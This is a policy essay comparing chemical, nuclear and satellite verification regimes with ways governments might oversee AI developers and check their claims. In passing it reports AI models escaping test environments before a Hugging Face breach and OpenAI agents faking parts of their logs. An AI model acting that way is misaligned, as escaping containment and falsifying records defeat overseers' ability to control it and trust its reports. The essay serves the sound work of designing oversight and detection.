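The United States went three years without making declarations under the chemical treaty, even with a supportive industry, a ratified treaty and a Senate majority. The incident channel with China has none of these advantages. An American president who wanted to promise regular declarations about private AI would therefore do better to get the law passed first, or to promise only what is possible under existing law.

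Section 404 of the chemical weapons statute is a good model for a federal law on AI disclosure. California's SB 53 already does part of what the chemical statute does by keeping incident reports out of public records. A federal equivalent would also list the facts that officials must send to named foreign governments. It could also copy the rule that makes the US government compensate companies for leaks abroad. An AI developer might accept more disclosure if it could recover its losses from the government, but lawmakers would worry about the size of the payouts. Losses from the theft of secrets from a developer worth more than a trillion dollars could be far larger than those from a stolen chemical process.

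Thresholds also transfer fairly well to AI if they are set in computing power. A developer knows how many operations it used to train a model, much as a factory manager knows how many tonnes left the plant. Governments could copy the two levels of the phosgene example by requiring a declaration above 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold, and some form of inspection above 10²⁶, the American states' threshold. Developers could report in bands, such as 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, so that rivals would not learn the exact amount. The administrative burden would be small, since the Commerce Department expected its abandoned 2024 rule to cover fewer than one company for every twenty organisations the British chemical authority handles each year.

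A single national authority for AI would help both the American and Chinese governments, because responsibility is split among state offices in America and among ministries and regulators in China. The chemical weapons treaty made each state choose one, so chemical officials in The Hague do not have to work out which American office represents the country.

Matching export and import reports could work for AI chips. If the United States reported the chips it sold to Malaysia and Malaysia reported the chips it received, each could check the other's figures without entering a data centre. Experience with the chemical weapons treaty suggests that the two governments should first agree on what to count and when, because otherwise most of their figures might differ for innocent reasons.

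Much of the rest depends on chemicals being physical substances. A tonne of phosgene is the same in Texas and Shandong, and two competent chemists who weigh it will get the same answer. Nobody has a comparable unit for a model's ability to break into computers. Its measured ability depends on the test, the tools it can use and the tester's effort. That ability also changes after training, when a developer gives the model better tools or more time to think. Developers get more ability out of the same computing power each year, so a threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers different dangers in 2026 than in 2023. Another state could learn from a declaration of computing power that a company had trained a large model, but not what the model could do.

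Chemical inspectors can also test a sample for particular substances the treaty bans, such as nerve agents. The United States and China have not agreed to forbid any kind of AI model, so an inspector in a data centre could confirm how many chips it held but would have no list of prohibited models to check against. States would have to agree on such a list before they could copy this part of the system, and undefined "minimum guardrails" do not provide one.

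The chemical system is also slow. Production figures arrive once a year, and the declarations cover what a plant makes but not accidents there. If a phosgene leak killed people in the next town, the company's Schedule 3 declaration would not have to mention it. Member states first changed the schedules in 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect, prompted by the attempted murder of Sergei Skripal with a nerve agent missing from the lists. For AI, yearly declarations could cover computing power and test procedures, but if a model entered a foreign hospital's network, notice would be needed within hours, and the chemical treaty offers no precedent for that.

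## How do states account abroad for nuclear material that companies hold?

International inspectors may be present whenever a factory that handles large amounts of plutonium is running, while a phosgene plant covered by the chemical weapons system may wait decades for an inspection. A few kilograms of plutonium can make a bomb, and some civilian plants process tonnes of it.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to make nuclear weapons and accept safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on all their civilian nuclear material. The IAEA's model for these agreements, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), places the duties on states, whoever owns the material. Each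 state must run a national system to account for and control the material, and must bind its companies through its own laws.

### From the factory to Vienna

The information passes through four sets of hands:

- The operator divides its plant into "material balance areas", zones where it can measure everything that enters and leaves. It records each batch and each change, and periodically counts what it actually holds. The records must survive for at least five years.
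- The national authority sets up the measuring and record-keeping rules and makes sure that operators follow them. If one plant ships 100 kg and the next receives 95 kg, the national system has to investigate the difference.
- The state reports changes in stock to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month, and the result of each physical count within 30 days of taking it. If it believes that material may be missing, it must send a special report "without delay".
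- The IAEA compares the reports with the plant's own records, measures material itself, takes duplicate samples and checks the operator's instruments. It can also install seals and cameras. Plutonium plants get at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection, most others get a week, and the IAEA may carry out some inspections with no notice at all.

The model agreement forbids the IAEA to share what it learns with other states, apart from details its governing board needs. Other governments mostly receive a conclusion, such as a finding that a country's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. Companies can therefore show inspectors their figures without revealing them to foreign competitors, which avoids much of the trade-secret problem that a direct notice from Washington to Beijing would raise.

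### A worked balance

Suppose a private plant makes reactor fuel from plutonium. Since its last physical count it has received 300 kg and shipped 290 kg.

| | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Held at the last count | 120.0 |
| Received since then | + 300.0 |
| Shipped since then | − 290.0 |
| Amount that should be there | 130.0 |
| Amount found at the new count | 127.6 |
| **Unaccounted for** | **2.4** |

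A difference like this can arise without theft, because every weighing and chemical analysis is slightly wrong and powder sticks inside the equipment. If the combined measurement errors have a standard deviation of 1 kg, a plant with no plutonium missing would show a shortage of 2.4 kg or more about once in 120 counts, which is rare enough to justify an investigation.

If the plant reports its figures honestly, the inspectors can rule out a loss of 8 kg of plutonium. The IAEA (2022) calls this a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. If 8 kg had gone, the measurements would have to be wrong by 5.6 standard deviations to show a shortage of only 2.4 kg, which is practically impossible.

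They could not do so with much poorer instruments. The limit follows from two choices about how often inspectors may be wrong:

1. Inspectors accept false alarms in 5% of counts. Errors exceed 1.645 standard deviations in one direction 5% of the time, so they raise the alarm when the shortage is larger than that.
2. They want to catch a real loss 95% of the time. The loss must then lie another 1.645 standard deviations above the alarm level, so that errors in the other direction rarely hide it.
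3. The smallest loss they can reliably detect is therefore 3.29 standard deviations. For that to be 8 kg or less, the standard deviation can be at most 8 ÷ 3.29, or about 2.4 kg.

This limit matches the shortage in the example only by coincidence. With an error of 1 kg, the plant can reliably detect a loss of about 3.3 kg. With an error of 3 kg, it would miss a loss of 8 kg about 15% of the time.

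Someone could steal a little material at a time, so the IAEA also adds up the differences between the recorded and measured amounts over several counts. Four shortages of 2.4 kg would total 9.6 kg, while the measurement errors, if independent, would combine to only about 2 kg.

An operator could also falsify the records so that the books balance. Inspectors check for this by taking their own measurements of containers. If the 127.6 kg were in 100 equal containers, a thief would have to empty seven of them to get 8 kg. Under the IAEA's sampling formula, inspectors who measured 29 containers chosen at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the empty ones.

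The 8 kg figure is partly a convention. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reports that an advisory group proposed the IAEA's detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not requirements. According to a Los Alamos report quoted by SRS Watch (2021), a group that monitors an American nuclear site, the US Energy Department uses 4 kg because it makes different assumptions about its adversary. At 4 kg, the largest acceptable error would fall to 1.2 kg.

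### Why big plants are harder to check

Measurement errors grow with the amount of material. The IAEA expects an error of about 0.5% at factories that make plutonium fuel and 1% at reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel. A 1% error on 300 kg is 3 kg, which is above the limit.

Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to reprocess 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) cites an estimate by Marvin Miller of MIT that with one count a year, inspectors could reliably detect a loss only if it was at least 246 kg, enough for 30 bombs. Weekly counts could in principle lower that threshold to 8 kg, but a full count takes about a week. Operators instead estimate the material inside the process while the plant runs, and inspectors add cameras and seals.

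The British reprocessing plant Thorp used such running estimates. In 2005 its operator found that a broken pipe had spilled liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium inside the plant. The leak had gone unnoticed for about eight months, although the operator had described its near-real-time accounting as "fully operational". Still, the accounting staff gave the first warning, because several safety instruments were not working.

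### Three ways to bind a company

In the United States, companies take on safeguards duties with their licences. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tells a company in writing that safeguards apply to its plant, and the company then reports its stocks and changes on government forms. Under the NRC's rule *Safeguards on Nuclear Material* (1980, since amended several times), the State Department passes the IAEA's notice of an inspection to the NRC. The NRC then tells the company and sends an employee to accompany the inspectors throughout. If someone the company does not recognise arrives claiming to be an IAEA inspector, the company must call the NRC within an hour. It must also answer the NRC's questions about a report within 20 days, unless the NRC sets another deadline.

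IAEA inspectors visit few American companies. Because the United States has nuclear weapons, it offers plants for safeguards voluntarily and leaves out any with direct national security significance. According to the NRC, the rules covered 263 licensees in about 2017, of whom the IAEA had chosen four. China has a similar voluntary agreement. For both countries and the other three nuclear-weapon states, the IAEA's yearly conclusion covers only "selected facilities", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

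The European Union binds companies directly. Under the 1957 treaty that created Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, operators report to the European Commission, whose own inspectors visit their plants. If a company breaks the rules, the Commission can issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, put the company under outside administrators for up to four months, or take away its nuclear material (European Union, *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, 2016).

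In 1990 the Commission chose administrators for Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a German fuel company in Lingen. That May, workers there left a pallet with boxes of low-enriched uranium, weighing about 147 kg, beside the store for empty containers. A colleague assumed that the containers were empty, changed the labels and sent them to the airport. The containers went by air to Seattle and by road to the parent company's plant in Richland, where a routine radiation check revealed the uranium. The Lingen company told the Commission the next day.

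The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990 relating to a procedure in application* (1990) accepted that nobody had intended to divert anything. But the company had neither announced nor recorded the export, and the Commission thought a warning too mild for such a serious mistake. The administrators could see every document and instruct any manager, though only on safeguards. They served from 21 August to 21 December, according to a court order in the company's legal challenge, published by the legal database Lexploria. The Commission used the same treaty article against a Portuguese research centre in its *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802 of 10 June 2021 pursuant to Article 83* (2021).

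This was a harsh penalty for a company that owned up within a day, and such penalties can discourage reporting. But a nuclear company gains little from silence, because the next count would reveal that uranium was missing. The receiving plant in Richland had also found the boxes. If an AI developer keeps quiet about a model's escape, there may never be a similar count to expose it.

Japan combines licensing with a specialised inspectorate. Under a 1957 law, a company needs the government's approval for its accounting rules and must report its stocks to the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The government has given much of the work to the Nuclear Material Control Center, a foundation that processes the reports and carries out inspections. Japanese inspectors often visit plants alongside IAEA inspectors and make their own measurements.

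Even with this system, large discrepancies lasted for years. At a plutonium fuel factory in Tokai, so much powder stuck to the equipment that by 1994 about 69 kg was unaccounted for. The operator, a state corporation, had built an instrument to measure the residue in place, but its error was about 15%, or 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a bomb's worth. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the equipment, but the operator resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, an American campaign group, made the dispute public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and by November 1996 less than 10 kg was unaccounted for.

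Japan announced in 2003 that it had measured 206 kg less plutonium at the nearby reprocessing plant than the estimated amount sent there since 1977. Within months it attributed all but 59 kg to waste and radioactive decay, but Lyman doubted that anyone could measure those losses so precisely. He also criticised the IAEA for letting such cases drag on without treating them as violations. A shortage within the range of measurement error is poor evidence of theft, and wrongly accusing Japan would also have damaged the system. The IAEA therefore had a reason for restraint, but a rival government might not wait years for an explanation.

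### Inspecting a centrifuge hall

Enrichment plants spin uranium gas in thousands of connected centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel at 5% or less, but an operator could rearrange the pipes and use the same machines to make weapons material at about 90%. Inspectors therefore wanted to see inside the centrifuge halls. The owners feared, with good reason, that visitors could learn enough by looking to copy the machines. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken centrifuge designs from his work in the Netherlands and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme.

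Between 1980 and 1983, six countries that had centrifuge technology or were developing it worked with the IAEA and Euratom to solve this in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. They were Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia. They agreed on "limited frequency unannounced access", which allowed inspectors to enter the centrifuge halls a few times a year, up to about 12 at larger plants, and required the operator to let them in within two hours. If inspectors had stayed outside the halls and relied on measuring the uranium that entered and left, a plant might have enriched uranium to a higher level without anyone outside noticing.

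Two hours gives an operator time to cover a sensitive component, but not to rebuild the pipework and remove the evidence. The centrifuge's most secret parts are inside a closed casing anyway. Under the arrangement the IAEA describes, inspectors look around, measure radiation, take samples and apply seals. Since the 1990s they have also wiped surfaces with clean cotton cloth. Laboratories can analyse individual particles from the cloth, each a few thousandths of a millimetre across, and a single particle can reveal enrichment above the declared level.

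A company can ask for a boundary around a secret process step, so that inspectors measure the nuclear material entering and leaving the enclosed area without needing to see inside. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement allows this, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets American companies propose it when they describe their plants. Companies can also keep their most sensitive drawings on site, where IAEA staff may examine them without taking copies to Vienna.

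These methods of managed access work because inspectors can find out how highly the plant enriched the uranium without learning how its machines do it, which the company wants to protect. The governments also negotiated the arrangement before most of the large plants existed, so that builders could plan for the visits.

### When the national system is weak

The IAEA verifies governments' accounts itself, but it inspects less in states that account well for their material. The model agreement lists what it should consider, including how independent the plant operators are from the state's accounting system, how promptly the state reports, how well its figures match the IAEA's own measurements, and how much material is unaccounted for. Even for states that do poorly, the agreement caps routine inspections, for example at 50 inspector-days a year per reactor.

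This gives governments and companies a reason to improve their accounts, since fewer inspections mean less disruption. The IAEA also sends advisory missions to states that want help with their national systems. If the agency still cannot get adequate information from a state, it can seek a special inspection of further sites. Its governing board can demand urgent action and report the state to the UN Security Council, as it did with North Korea in 1993.

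Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors were checking the material that Iraq had declared while its government ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. Better accounting would not have exposed that programme. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that states can choose to accept. Those that do must declare more, including related research and manufacturing, and give inspectors access to more places.

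### What could play the part of plutonium in AI?

Advanced chips are the easiest candidate to count because, like finished fuel rods and unlike plutonium powder, they are separate items, so none should be unaccounted for. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have collected much of the information needed for a count from data-centre operators. If a company held 50,000 chips, sold 2,000 and could then show only 47,000, officials would know to ask about the other 1,000. But another state could not learn from a correct count what the company had done with its chips, which in this respect are more like centrifuges than uranium.

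Computing time comes closer to describing that use. A company could account for every hour its chips were available, dividing the total among training, experiments, customers and idle time. But the same percentage error again matters more at larger scale. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, an unexplained 1% of a year's work on 10,000 chips comes to about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eightieth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the American state laws. On a million chips, it comes to 1.3 × 10²⁶, enough to hide a training run above the threshold. The largest developers would therefore need much more accurate accounts than small ones, just as Rokkasho does compared with smaller plants. Even accurate totals would not be enough, because a dishonest company could record a training run as work for customers. Governments would need some independent way to check those entries.

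Model weights are what an adversary would most want to steal, but they are the least suited to accounting. Removing plutonium from a plant leaves less there to count, while copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a later count would find nothing missing. A copy can also cross a border over the internet, with no cargo for customs officers to check. Safeguards for weights would have to rely more on the measures nuclear inspectors use to supplement accounting, such as seals, cameras and records of who had access.

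One nuclear reporting rule would transfer well to AI model weights. A state must send the IAEA a special report if the containment around nuclear material has unexpectedly changed so much that someone could have removed some of it without permission, even if there is no proof of theft. California, by contrast, counts unauthorised access to weights as a reportable incident only if death or injury results. A similar rule for weights would require a report when a developer discovered that an intruder could have copied them.

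Accounts of chips or computing would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was using its own equipment for a test it had planned, so its accounts could still have been accurate. Nuclear safeguards are meant to detect material leaving peaceful use, while plant safety is mainly covered by other rules and agencies. Governments have also not agreed on an AI equivalent of the 8 kg figure for nuclear material, and a fixed number of operations would soon be out of date.

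The United States and China, the leading AI powers, are also poor precedents. As nuclear-weapon states, they open only selected plants to the IAEA, so neither has had to accept for its own industry the inspections that Japan and Germany accept. Euratom is a better precedent because its inspectors cover civilian plants in France as well as in states without nuclear weapons, and covered those in Britain until it left in 2020. In 2002 they found that an unacceptable amount of plutonium was unaccounted for at a French plant in Cadarache, and they took about two years to accept the company's explanation. But France and Britain were allies of the states inspecting them and had agreed to a common authority over their companies before inspections began.

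## What has licensing satellite companies let governments promise?

Governments accepted a duty to supervise private companies in space when few such companies existed. Article VI of the *Outer Space Treaty*, in force since 1967, makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which "shall require authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. The clause was a Cold War compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted only governments to operate in space, and the United States, which wanted to allow private companies.

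Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty seems to require more of states than the diligence that judges expect of those sponsoring deep-seabed mining. Many space lawyers think that when a company breaks the treaty, its state has broken it too. States also have a financial reason to supervise companies, because under a 1972 convention a state that launches a satellite must pay for damage the satellite causes on the ground, even if nobody was careless. The United States therefore makes launch companies buy insurance.

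A government still needs a domestic law before it can supervise anyone. Montgomery (2018) argued in *US Regulators May Not Prevent Private Space Activity* that American regulators cannot block a company on the basis of Article VI alone. Congress passed such a law for private imaging satellites in 1992, before any existed. It authorised the Commerce Department to license their operators. By 2020, 51 American operators held 73 licences from the department's National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

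### What a licence requires

The duty covers anyone who operates an imaging satellite from the United States, and any American who operates one from elsewhere. eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the government's online text of the rules, lists the terms that every licence contains. Among other things, the operator must:

- get approval before changing any fact recorded in the licence, such as a satellite's orbit or the sharpness of its images
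- report an anomaly within seven days of detecting it
- certify each year that the recorded facts are still accurate
- let officials inspect any part of the system on 48 hours' notice
- offer any government, on request and on reasonable terms, the raw images of that government's own territory, unless the law or the licence forbids it

The last duty follows a principle that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1986 to benefit countries that satellites photograph. It is a rare case of a licence requiring a private firm to offer information to foreign governments, but the information is about those governments' own land, not about the firm.

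Under a convention on registering space objects, states also report each private satellite's launch, basic orbit and general function to the United Nations. Other countries can check the orbit with radar and telescopes, but the description of its function may be a single vague phrase.

Some licences carry a further condition, known as shutter control. If the secretary of defence or state decides that national security or foreign policy requires it, the Commerce Department can order the operator to stop collecting or selling certain images for a time. The order should apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary", according to *Blind Spots* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026). As of May 2026, the government had never formally issued such an order.

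### The limit on images of Israel

Congress made the clearest promise to another country. A 1996 amendment, named after Senators Jon Kyl and Jeff Bingaman, allows American licences for images of Israel only if the images are "no more detailed or precise" than those on sale from commercial sources. In practice, officials compare them with what foreign firms sell. For more than two decades the limit was 2 metres per pixel, according to NPR (2023). A parked car is about two pixels long at that resolution. NPR noted that no such limit protected the United States itself.

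Israel could rely on this promise because it was in a statute and in every licence, so a change of president did not affect it. But the promise protected Israel only while American companies led the market. In July 2020 the American government found that foreign companies readily sold images of Israel at 0.4 metres, and it relaxed its own limit to match, as the Commerce Department's *New Limits on Satellite Imaging of Israel* records. At that resolution, the same car is about eleven pixels long.

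### How foreign competition weakened the power

That year the Commerce Department applied similar reasoning to the whole industry. NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the notice that introduced the current rules, counted more than 250 foreign imaging systems that had started work or been planned since 2006. American radar satellites could not sell images sharper than 0.5 metres, while some foreign competitors sold them at 0.24 metres. The agency concluded that such limits no longer protected secrets and that American rules had arguably pushed some operators to set up abroad.

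The rules now sort satellites by who else sells similar images:

| Who already sells similar images | Can the government order a halt? | Other limits on operation |
|---|---|---|
| **Tier 1:** foreign sources or others outside American licensing | No | Only those required by statute |
| **Tier 2:** American licensees only | Yes | Limits on photographing other satellites |
| **Tier 3:** nobody | Yes | The same, plus temporary conditions, normally for up to three years |

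A satellite moves to a lower tier when foreign companies catch up, so the government loses some of its power over it without a vote or new rule. The Commerce Department announced that officials also gave up the power to add conditions on their own initiative to licences they had already issued.

This reasoning holds for images, because a buyer who cannot get a picture from an American firm can order it from a French one. The burden falls on the government, which now has to hide or move whatever it does not want photographed.

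### Buying, switching off and asking

When Washington has wanted images withheld, it has used means other than an order. In October 2001, as the war in Afghanistan began, the Pentagon bought all the available time over the country on Ikonos, the only commercial satellite that could photograph it in high resolution. The exclusive contract cost more than $1.9 million, according to KeepTrack (2026), a satellite-tracking site. News organisations might have challenged an order in court as censorship, but they had little basis for challenging a purchase.

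In March 2025 the US government suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images that Washington had bought and shared, as part of President Trump's pause in aid and intelligence. It did not have to order any satellite company to do this, because it controlled the accounts. Washington ended the pause after talks with Ukraine on 11 March. CJR reported that governments around the world then showed more interest in having their own satellites.

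The widest restrictions came with the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran in 2026. Planet Labs, a Californian company that photographs most of the Earth's land every day, tightened access in stages:

- On 6 March it delayed new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days.
- On 11 March it lengthened the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases.
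- On 4 April it stopped releasing images of the region indefinitely, except case by case, and applied this to images taken since about 9 March.

Planet told customers that the government had asked all imagery providers to do this "voluntarily". Vantor (formerly Maxar), its main American rival, also limited access but said it was following its own policy and had received no explicit request.

It is unclear whether the Commerce Department could have ordered Planet to stop. Airbus of France sells images at least as sharp, which suggests Planet belongs in Tier 1. But no other commercial operator photographs the Earth as often as Planet, and frequency is part of the comparison under the rules.

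A request also has advantages for the government, because it needs no finding by a cabinet secretary and the limits on an order's area and length do not apply. A company can refuse in theory, but defence and intelligence work is the fastest-growing part of Planet's business. The government had a serious reason to ask, since an Iranian drone had killed six American service members at a port in Kuwait and newer pictures might have helped Iran aim. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay would have solved that problem. He suspected that embarrassment explained the rest of the restriction, because satellite images had helped to show that the United States had probably struck an Iranian school, killing 175 people.

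The restrictions have been hard to follow from outside. *Breaking Orbital Silence* (SatNews, 2026) reported in July that Planet had restored its Middle East images, and the reseller Apollo Mapping said in October that the closed zones had shrunk significantly. But in November, *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) cited a New York Times report that restrictions covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. According to the Israeli site NEWSru.co.il, the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the industry, especially the government's regular suppliers. The site also reported a warning from Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the Commerce Department's space office, that China could easily supply the same pictures.

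Iran had already shown that a blackout by American firms could hide little. Its media published 128 satellite images of damage to American bases. The Washington Post checked 109 of them against free images from a European government programme and counted at least 228 damaged structures and pieces of equipment at 15 sites (Kelevitch, 2026, *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*). In May the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying Iran with imagery. In July, after an American diplomatic protest, the European Union delayed the release of images of the Gulf of Oman.

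In *From Imagery to Targeting* (Articles of War, 2026), the legal scholar Raoul Cardellini Leipertz argued that states should not leave such decisions to companies, but should use licence conditions or formal directions where feasible, in line with their duty of continuing supervision. Other countries would also find it easier to read the terms of a formal restriction than to reconstruct a private request.

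### Pictures that no government had promised

While governments arranged for companies to withhold images, the industry revealed a great deal about other states. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, news organisations showed the damage using civilian satellite images. Wilson (2021) sees this coverage as the end of governments' monopoly on watching the Earth from above. Satellite images have since documented mass graves in Ukraine and detention camps in China.

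Commercial satellite images have helped governments too. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Biden administration publicly described the Russian build-up. Nextgov's *As satellite images reshape conflict, security worries mount* (2022) reports that, according to the defence under-secretary Robert Moultrie, having commercial images they could share made it easier for officials to declassify their analysis quickly. The government could point to a company's picture without revealing what its own spy satellites could see.

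This openness came from companies' freedom to sell images, not from any duty to inform other states. By licensing Planet, the United States did not promise to keep Russia or China informed about anything. Other states could not count on the images either, since Planet stopped supplying them within days of an American war. Companies are also free to withhold images, and in May 2024 Ukraine announced an understanding with unnamed satellite companies to limit the distribution of images of its territory.

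### Continuing supervision for AI

Unlike an export licence, a rule like Article VI would cover an AI developer's work at home, including training runs and tests inside the company. The American satellite terms suggest what a licence under such a rule could contain:

| Term in a satellite licence | Possible term for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Approval before changing a recorded fact | Approval before training a larger model than the licence describes |
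| Report of any anomaly within seven days | The same, including anomalies in internal tests |
| Yearly certificate that the facts are accurate | Yearly certificate of models and computing power |
| Inspection on 48 hours' notice | Inspection of logs and test systems on the same notice |
| Images of a country's territory, offered to its government | Logs of what a model did in a country's computers, offered to its government |

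The second term would close much of the gap in California's law. The satellite rules define an anomaly as an unexpected event that "could indicate a significant technical malfunction or security threat", so an event can qualify even if nobody has died. Under this definition, OpenAI would have had to report the escapes that preceded the Hugging Face breach once it noticed them.

The last term might help other states most. If an American model entered a hospital's servers in Shanghai, Chinese officials could ask the developer directly for records of what the model did there, subject to a security exception like the one in the satellite licence.

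Duties to report should also survive foreign competition better than duties to withhold. Ordering Planet to withhold a picture achieves little if Airbus sells the same one, but a report about an American company's accident is just as useful when the company has competitors abroad. The 2020 rules reflect this difference. They freed Tier 1 satellites from shutter control but kept anomaly reports, yearly certificates and inspections for every operator. Companies may still move abroad to escape the paperwork, so the burden has to stay light. The satellite rules limit it by giving officials 60 days to decide on an application and requiring them to presume that the applicant will comply.

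If a treaty required states to supervise companies continuously, a state also could not defend itself by saying that it had never asked them about incidents.

The duty would not by itself determine what a government must forbid or disclose. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states ensure that companies comply with the treaty, but the treaty has no rule against selling pictures of foreign bases, so China could let its firms sell them without breaking it. The United States and China could each license their AI developers, supervise them closely and tell each other nothing. To require disclosure, they would have to add a duty to notify, like the one in Article V, which requires states to immediately report any dangers to astronauts that they discover in space.

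AI is also harder to supervise than satellites. Other countries can see a launch, while a training run happens indoors. A satellite's operator keeps control of it in orbit, but a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so supervision of an open model would have to mostly happen before release. In 1967 almost no private space companies existed to oppose the rule, whereas Anthropic alone was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market in November.

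## Can governments check what AI firms tell them before vouching for it?

A government could supervise its AI developers as closely as Washington supervises satellite operators and still get most of its information from them. It needs an independent way to check a developer's claim before repeating it to another state, and whether it has one depends on what the claim is about.

### Five kinds of statement

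| A developer's statement | Evidence | Who holds it | How officials could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"We trained this model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations"** | Job records, chip counts, electricity use | The developer, its cloud supplier, the power company | Compare the records with chip sales and power bills, or re-run part of the training |
| **"The model failed our test for help with bioweapons"** | The model, the questions and its answers | The developer | Repeat the test |
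| **"Nobody can steal the weights"** | Access logs, network plans, staff vetting | The developer and its security contractors | Hire hackers to try |
| **"We have had no serious incident"** | Logs of every run, staff messages | The developer, its staff, any victims | Search the logs and question staff |
| **"We have no secret project"** | Chips, power and people that nobody can account for | Chip makers, power companies, staff, intelligence agencies | Account for every large group of chips |

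Firms' claims about computing power and test results are the easiest to check, because officials can repeat the measurements. Claims about security are harder to check, because even if hired hackers fail to steal a model's weights, more skilled hackers or those with more time might succeed.

The last two statements are claims that something did not happen, which no single document can prove. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 long tests of its agents in a month, and a model escapes in three of them. Officials who read 1,000 random logs would have a 27% chance of seeing at least one of the three. They would have to read about 6,300 for a 95% chance. Software could read all 10,000, but that would help only if the logs were accurate, and OpenAI's agents faked parts of theirs last summer.

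Victims may know about an incident before any official does, as Hugging Face did with a breach last summer. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a Chinese business report on the EU's new enforcement powers.

### The public testers in 2026

CAISI, the American testing body, has the least money and the least stable leadership. It is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The Commerce Department hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of the parent institute took over as acting director (Bennet,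 *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). The centre's new name, abbreviated CAISSI, includes Trump's term "super intelligence".

Two former officials told the AP that CAISI's staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think the arrangement might bring it prominence and money. The centre also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Both changes matter abroad because a Chinese or French official who hears that CAISI found a model safe would want to know whether it has ever found one unsafe and been free to say so. Published reports were the easiest way to find out. A House committee advanced a bill in June to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by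 House Science* (2026).

UK AISI is much larger. It had about 250 staff in August 2025, some 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It still publishes results, including a comparison which found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Anyone can download the two open models and repeat their half of the comparison.

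Britain's testers can see American models only as long as the companies are willing. In September the White House asked the companies to withhold new models from Britain until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report cited in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Access resumed after 17 days, during which Britain could not have vouched for a new American model, however good its testers were.

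The EU's AI Office can demand information that the other two have to ask for. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It can also interview a company's staff and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. But it is short of staff. Agence Europe put the total at more than 140, with just over 40 in the AI safety unit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in the unit that evaluates models, and McNeil reported that the Commission was adding 38. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued that the safety and compliance units alone need at least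 200.

| | CAISI | UK AISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff** | "Tiny", in ABC News' description | About 250 in August 2025 | Over 140, about 40 of them on AI safety |
| **Money** | $10 million a year | About $80 million a year, before the extra £120 million | €46.5 million to start with |
| **Can it demand a model?** | No | No | Yes, since August 2026 |
| **Does it see unreleased models?** | When developers lend them | When developers lend them | Disputed |

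The dispute in the last row is about what the law covers before a model is released. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the New York Times found that the Act generally exempts testing done before release, which left the legal status of the Hugging Face breach unclear. Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK Can Learn from Anthropic’s Mythos* points to wording in the Act about risks "along the entire lifecycle of the model", and suggests the office may get some oversight of a model that its developer plans to sell in Europe. The office probably can't oversee a model that an American company keeps for its own use.

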